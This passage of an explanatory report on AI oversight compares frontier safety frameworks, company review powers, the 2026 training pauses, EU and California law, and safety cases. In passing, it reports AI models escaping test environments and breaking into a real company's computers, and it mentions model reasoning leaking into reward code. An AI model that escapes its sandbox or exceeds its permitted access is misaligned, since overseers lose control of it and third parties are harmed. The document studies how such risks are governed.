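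Audits compensate for this only in part. In an invented example, the AI system decides 900 projects and overlooks a serious risk in nine of them. If auditors examine a random 5% of the decisions, the chance that their sample includes at least one of the nine is

$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 0.37$$

Auditors could do better by choosing projects that involve children or new technology. But even a good audit can't prevent the first harm if auditors look at the project only after its launch.

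Meta went ahead with automation. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that the company was cutting jobs in its risk organisation, and that Protti had told staff that automated reviews reduced the need for some roles. Having fewer reviewers would make it harder to return to the old process if the automated one worked badly. Current and former employees say Meta's agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, requires privacy reviews, which limits how far Meta can take automation.

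### When companies bring in responsible-AI staff

Many technology companies employ people to look for unfairness and other harm in AI products, often under the name "responsible AI". Interviews with them suggest that human review was often late and weak even without automation. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. They found that companies mostly acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the prospect of regulation. It was often unclear who was responsible for the work, so it depended on individuals who cared about it. The practitioners wanted companies to assess harm routinely during development, with clear responsibility and support from senior managers.

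*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews with people who had to get ethics into product development. These workers had trouble getting attention because their companies organised everything around launches. Managers set goals in numbers, which put concerns that are hard to measure at a disadvantage, as the testers of GPT-4o later found. The workers relied on good relationships with product teams to learn about plans and persuade people to change them, but frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships. Raising a concern could also put their careers at risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

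This kind of influence can get a reviewer into early meetings without a rule requiring it, but it can disappear when one sympathetic manager leaves. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, because the samples are small and people frustrated with their employer may be more willing to talk. The interviews also predate most companies' use of generative AI. But in 2025 Krieger described a similar problem at Meta, where product managers and engineers had little incentive to put privacy first.

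## Who can hold back a model: company rules and the law

The responsible-AI staff in those interviews mostly had to rely on persuasion. But large developers have written down who reviews their most capable models and who decides what happens to them. Twelve companies published such policies after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, list the dangerous abilities a company tests for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the protections required for each.

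*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding, and one of the researchers was the lead author of the paper it came from. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the others could improve a lot without inventing anything. The scores cover what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do.

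Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior officer responsible for risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

### Four companies compared

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with policies the other three companies published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

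| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Staff experts, sometimes outsiders | Staff, who write a safety case | Staff, who assess abilities and safeguards |
| When | Before release, and during development for the most dangerous abilities | Every three to six months, with extra reports on much more capable models | Before release, and before wide internal use for some dangers | During and after pretraining, and before release |
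| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A company governance body | Executives in charge of AI governance |
| Can reviewers block? | The group advises, but a board committee can halt a release | The officer's approval is required, while other reviewers advise | The governance body can | Reviewers recommend |
| Who appoints them | OpenAI's leadership appoints the group | Not specified for the officer | Not specified | Microsoft |
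| Who changes the rules | OpenAI's leadership, with the group's advice | The board, after consulting a trust | Google DeepMind | Microsoft, after review by its chief responsible AI officer |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, has the strongest formal power in the table. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company under a nonprofit foundation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions. The committee now belongs to the foundation and can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's.

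That gives the committee some independence from the people who have to sell the product. But the committee depends on OpenAI's managers to brief it about test results, so it may not hear about a concern that never becomes a formal finding, like the testers' unease about GPT-4o.

An approval board can also fail because nobody consults it, as happened at Microsoft. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve either company's release of a model above a certain level of ability. In 2024 the New York Times reported former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that some had, and that the board had not reviewed them. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to prevent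 a wider release after it found out. The people running the test may not have considered a small trial a release, which is a good reason for rules to define "release".

### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the procedure in more detail than the others. Staff experts write a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can continue.

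The officer also approves individual decisions about models, checks major contracts against the policy, interprets its wording and receives reports of violations. This is real authority, but the policy does not say who appoints the officer or sets their pay, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. An officer whom the chief executive can replace is in a weaker position than the holders of technical authority at NASA, who are paid from outside the project.

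After the two executives decide, they send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and elect a majority of its board. Normally the board and the trust only receive the decision, but both must approve it if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway.

Employees can also report a suspected violation anonymously, and if the report concerns the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report, so if executives misdescribed it in public, some of their own staff would probably notice.

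The policy is less strict about timing than about procedure. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every release. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly. A later Risk Report must also examine whether earlier decisions to begin internal use were reasonable. The policy requires no waiting period or particular test before staff can use a new model, so the 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview went beyond what it requires.

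Outside review comes late too. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviewers finish before the board and the trust review the report. For now, the reviewers' main leverage is that they can publish their criticism. Under an April 2026 change, the trust can request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewer, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026).

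Without such a request, Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review only if the public version of the report omits important information and a model is "highly capable". The second condition has a technical meaning. Either AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost, or AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress in a way likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic gives an example of doubling: if models normally improve as much in a year as they would from a 9-fold increase in resources, doubled progress means two such steps in a year, or

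$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the rate of progress must rise. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a 3-fold increase a year without AI, but AI kept it at 9-fold. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress (since $3 \times 3 = 9$), yet this part of the threshold would not apply. Anthropic reasons that steady progress is less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. That is sensible for detecting a runaway, but the same threshold also determines when outsiders must review the company's reasoning, and their review might be useful well before that point.

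### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and the other covers stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

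Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast development goes, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

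Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. This may be the most likely case, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether a condition applies.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. Stelling and colleagues had warned a year earlier that if policies measure risk relative to competitors, standards could fall everywhere at once. If three companies each promise only to be as careful as the other two, all three can become less careful without breaking a promise. OpenAI had already allowed itself in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival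 released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company that is more careful than the rest. But every company can make it, and outsiders can't easily tell which one is right. Requiring the board and the trust to approve decisions based on such comparisons partly addresses this, but both belong to the company whose argument they have to judge.

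Inside the company, employees who thought the safeguards were inadequate could also point to the old promise as a public commitment to stop. Now they have to convince executives that stopping would be wise. But the promise was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic could rewrite it. The company has published nine versions of the policy in less than three years. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 security standard, it narrowed that standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that such insiders made little difference to the dangers in question. That may be right, but the company was still able to loosen a requirement just before it had to meet it.

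### When companies have held a model back

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it paused that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing down. According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

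This is the clearest public example of a developer holding back a model before pretraining. For a company three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay takes up about half of that lead. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

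OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*. OpenAI's earlier pause, in August, was reactive, following an unreleased model's escape from its test environment, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reported that OpenAI was slowing both development and releases. Nolan quotes a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". The November delays came closer to that than the August pause did, though by then both companies were under heavy public pressure.

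Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This wait is fourteen times as long as the hold on Mythos Preview, but it could have the same weakness if few people use the model during that time.

The reports present all these delays as decisions by the companies and their chief executives, and don't describe a committee or risk officer overruling a chief executive who wanted to continue. The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI gave up after its researchers raised concerns. So there is good evidence that reviewers can persuade managers who are willing to listen, but hardly any about what reviewers' formal powers would achieve if managers resisted. Some refusals may have gone unreported, since companies have little reason to publicise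 them.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks delays of this length are far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. That is longer than the US lead over China allows, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. He and Amodei disagree largely about how long it takes to learn to control very capable AI. If a few months of extra work is enough, a company can take that time itself, but no reviewer inside one company can secure a delay of many years.

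### What the law requires at each stage

Two laws apply directly to these policies, and neither generally makes a developer wait for a regulator's permission.

| Stage | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Tell the European Commission within two weeks once the model meets, or will meet, a computing threshold; run lighter tests at points the company sets | Publish a policy for managing catastrophic risk and follow it |
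| Before internal use | No separate approval, though the code covers a model's whole life | No approval, but the policy must cover internal use, and the largest developers send the state regular summaries of its risks |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment and report on it to the Commission's AI Office | Publish a report on the model by the time of release |

In the EU, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a safety framework that meets certain criteria. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its sale and impose fines, even after the developer has decided to release it.

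California relies more on the company's own promises. A large developer that breaks its published policy faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. For comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. The embarrassment may matter more than the size of the fine, but the arrangement gives companies some reason to make few promises and word them vaguely. The heavier duties in SB 53 and in New York's similar RAISE Act apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, a threshold that Lawfare describes as a way to protect smaller developers.

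A 2026 US executive order created a voluntary review scheme (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Agencies set a secret test to decide which models count as especially capable. Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. This review comes earlier than most pre-release tests, because trusted partners often get a model before the public does. But the developer's own staff may have used the model for weeks by then.

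Amodei wants the law to apply earlier in development. According to Deutscher, he would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts developing a new model or is about to use one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block training or release above certain levels of ability until safety had caught up. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people and would require proof of sufficient safeguards at each new level.

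Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. They could solve the problem OpenAI's committee has, because they would see test results without waiting for a briefing. But in Ortutay's account, their task is to assess safety practices independently, while the government would have the power to block a model.

### Does the EU's law cover tests before release?

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 exposed an uncertainty in EU law. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act therefore does not cover the tests during which the break-ins happened.

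The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Neither company intended its models to leave the simulation. A lawyer for the developers could therefore argue that even when a model breaks into a real company's computers, the accident is still part of a laboratory test.

The Commission could answer that its code requires developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and that a rule about dangerous models makes little sense if it doesn't cover the period when those models have the fewest safeguards. That is a persuasive policy argument, but a voluntary code can't extend the law it is based on. The developers' case is probably strongest for a model they never meant to sell, such as the research model behind one of Anthropic's break-ins,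 and it is weaker for an early version of a model that later went on sale.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Those investigations, if opened, may settle how early in development the law applies. If the exemption is read broadly, the EU could not act on most of the harm that happens before release, however strong its powers are afterwards.

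### Safety cases

Several of these rules call for a developer to argue that a model is safe, instead of listing the tests it must pass. Engineers call this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case diagrammed in the same notation, which divides a main claim into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence.

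AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their policies. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers use the name but leave out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is scrapped, whereas the AI versions mostly justify a finished model. The main reason for trusting safety cases is their record in those other industries, and AI developers can't rely on that record if they drop the parts of the method that produced it.

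Developers have more options if they start the safety case before pretraining, when they can still filter the training data. Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard, then reduce what they can't remove, and finally ask somebody to accept responsibility for what remains. For knowledge of biological weapons, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case that starts with the pretraining data and, because the data are too large to clean completely, adds post-training and further safeguards. O'Brien's filtering experiment suggests that developers can do more with the pretraining data than Feakins and colleagues assume.

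The researchers they criticise have a good reply. In one of the founding papers on AI safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues deliberately concentrated on deployment, but said their method could also be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute have discussed a separate safety case for pretraining. A more basic argument for concentrating on the finished model is that nobody can predict from a training plan whether a language model will deceive its users, whereas an engineer can calculate much of an engine's strength from its design. A careful process may still produce a dangerous model, so developers have to rely mostly on tests of the actual model, and they have the most evidence when they decide whether to deploy it.

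That is a strong argument against relying on the process alone, but a weaker one for leaving it out. For instance, tests of the finished model might never have revealed that Mythos Preview's reasoning had leaked to its reward code. Feakins and colleagues also oppose splitting the argument into separate cases for pretraining and deployment, because a decision at one stage affects the evidence at the next.

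A longer safety case can still become a formality, a problem engineers call "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Starting earlier doesn't prevent a safety case from becoming a formality. Boeing had an early assessment of MCAS but didn't keep it up to date.
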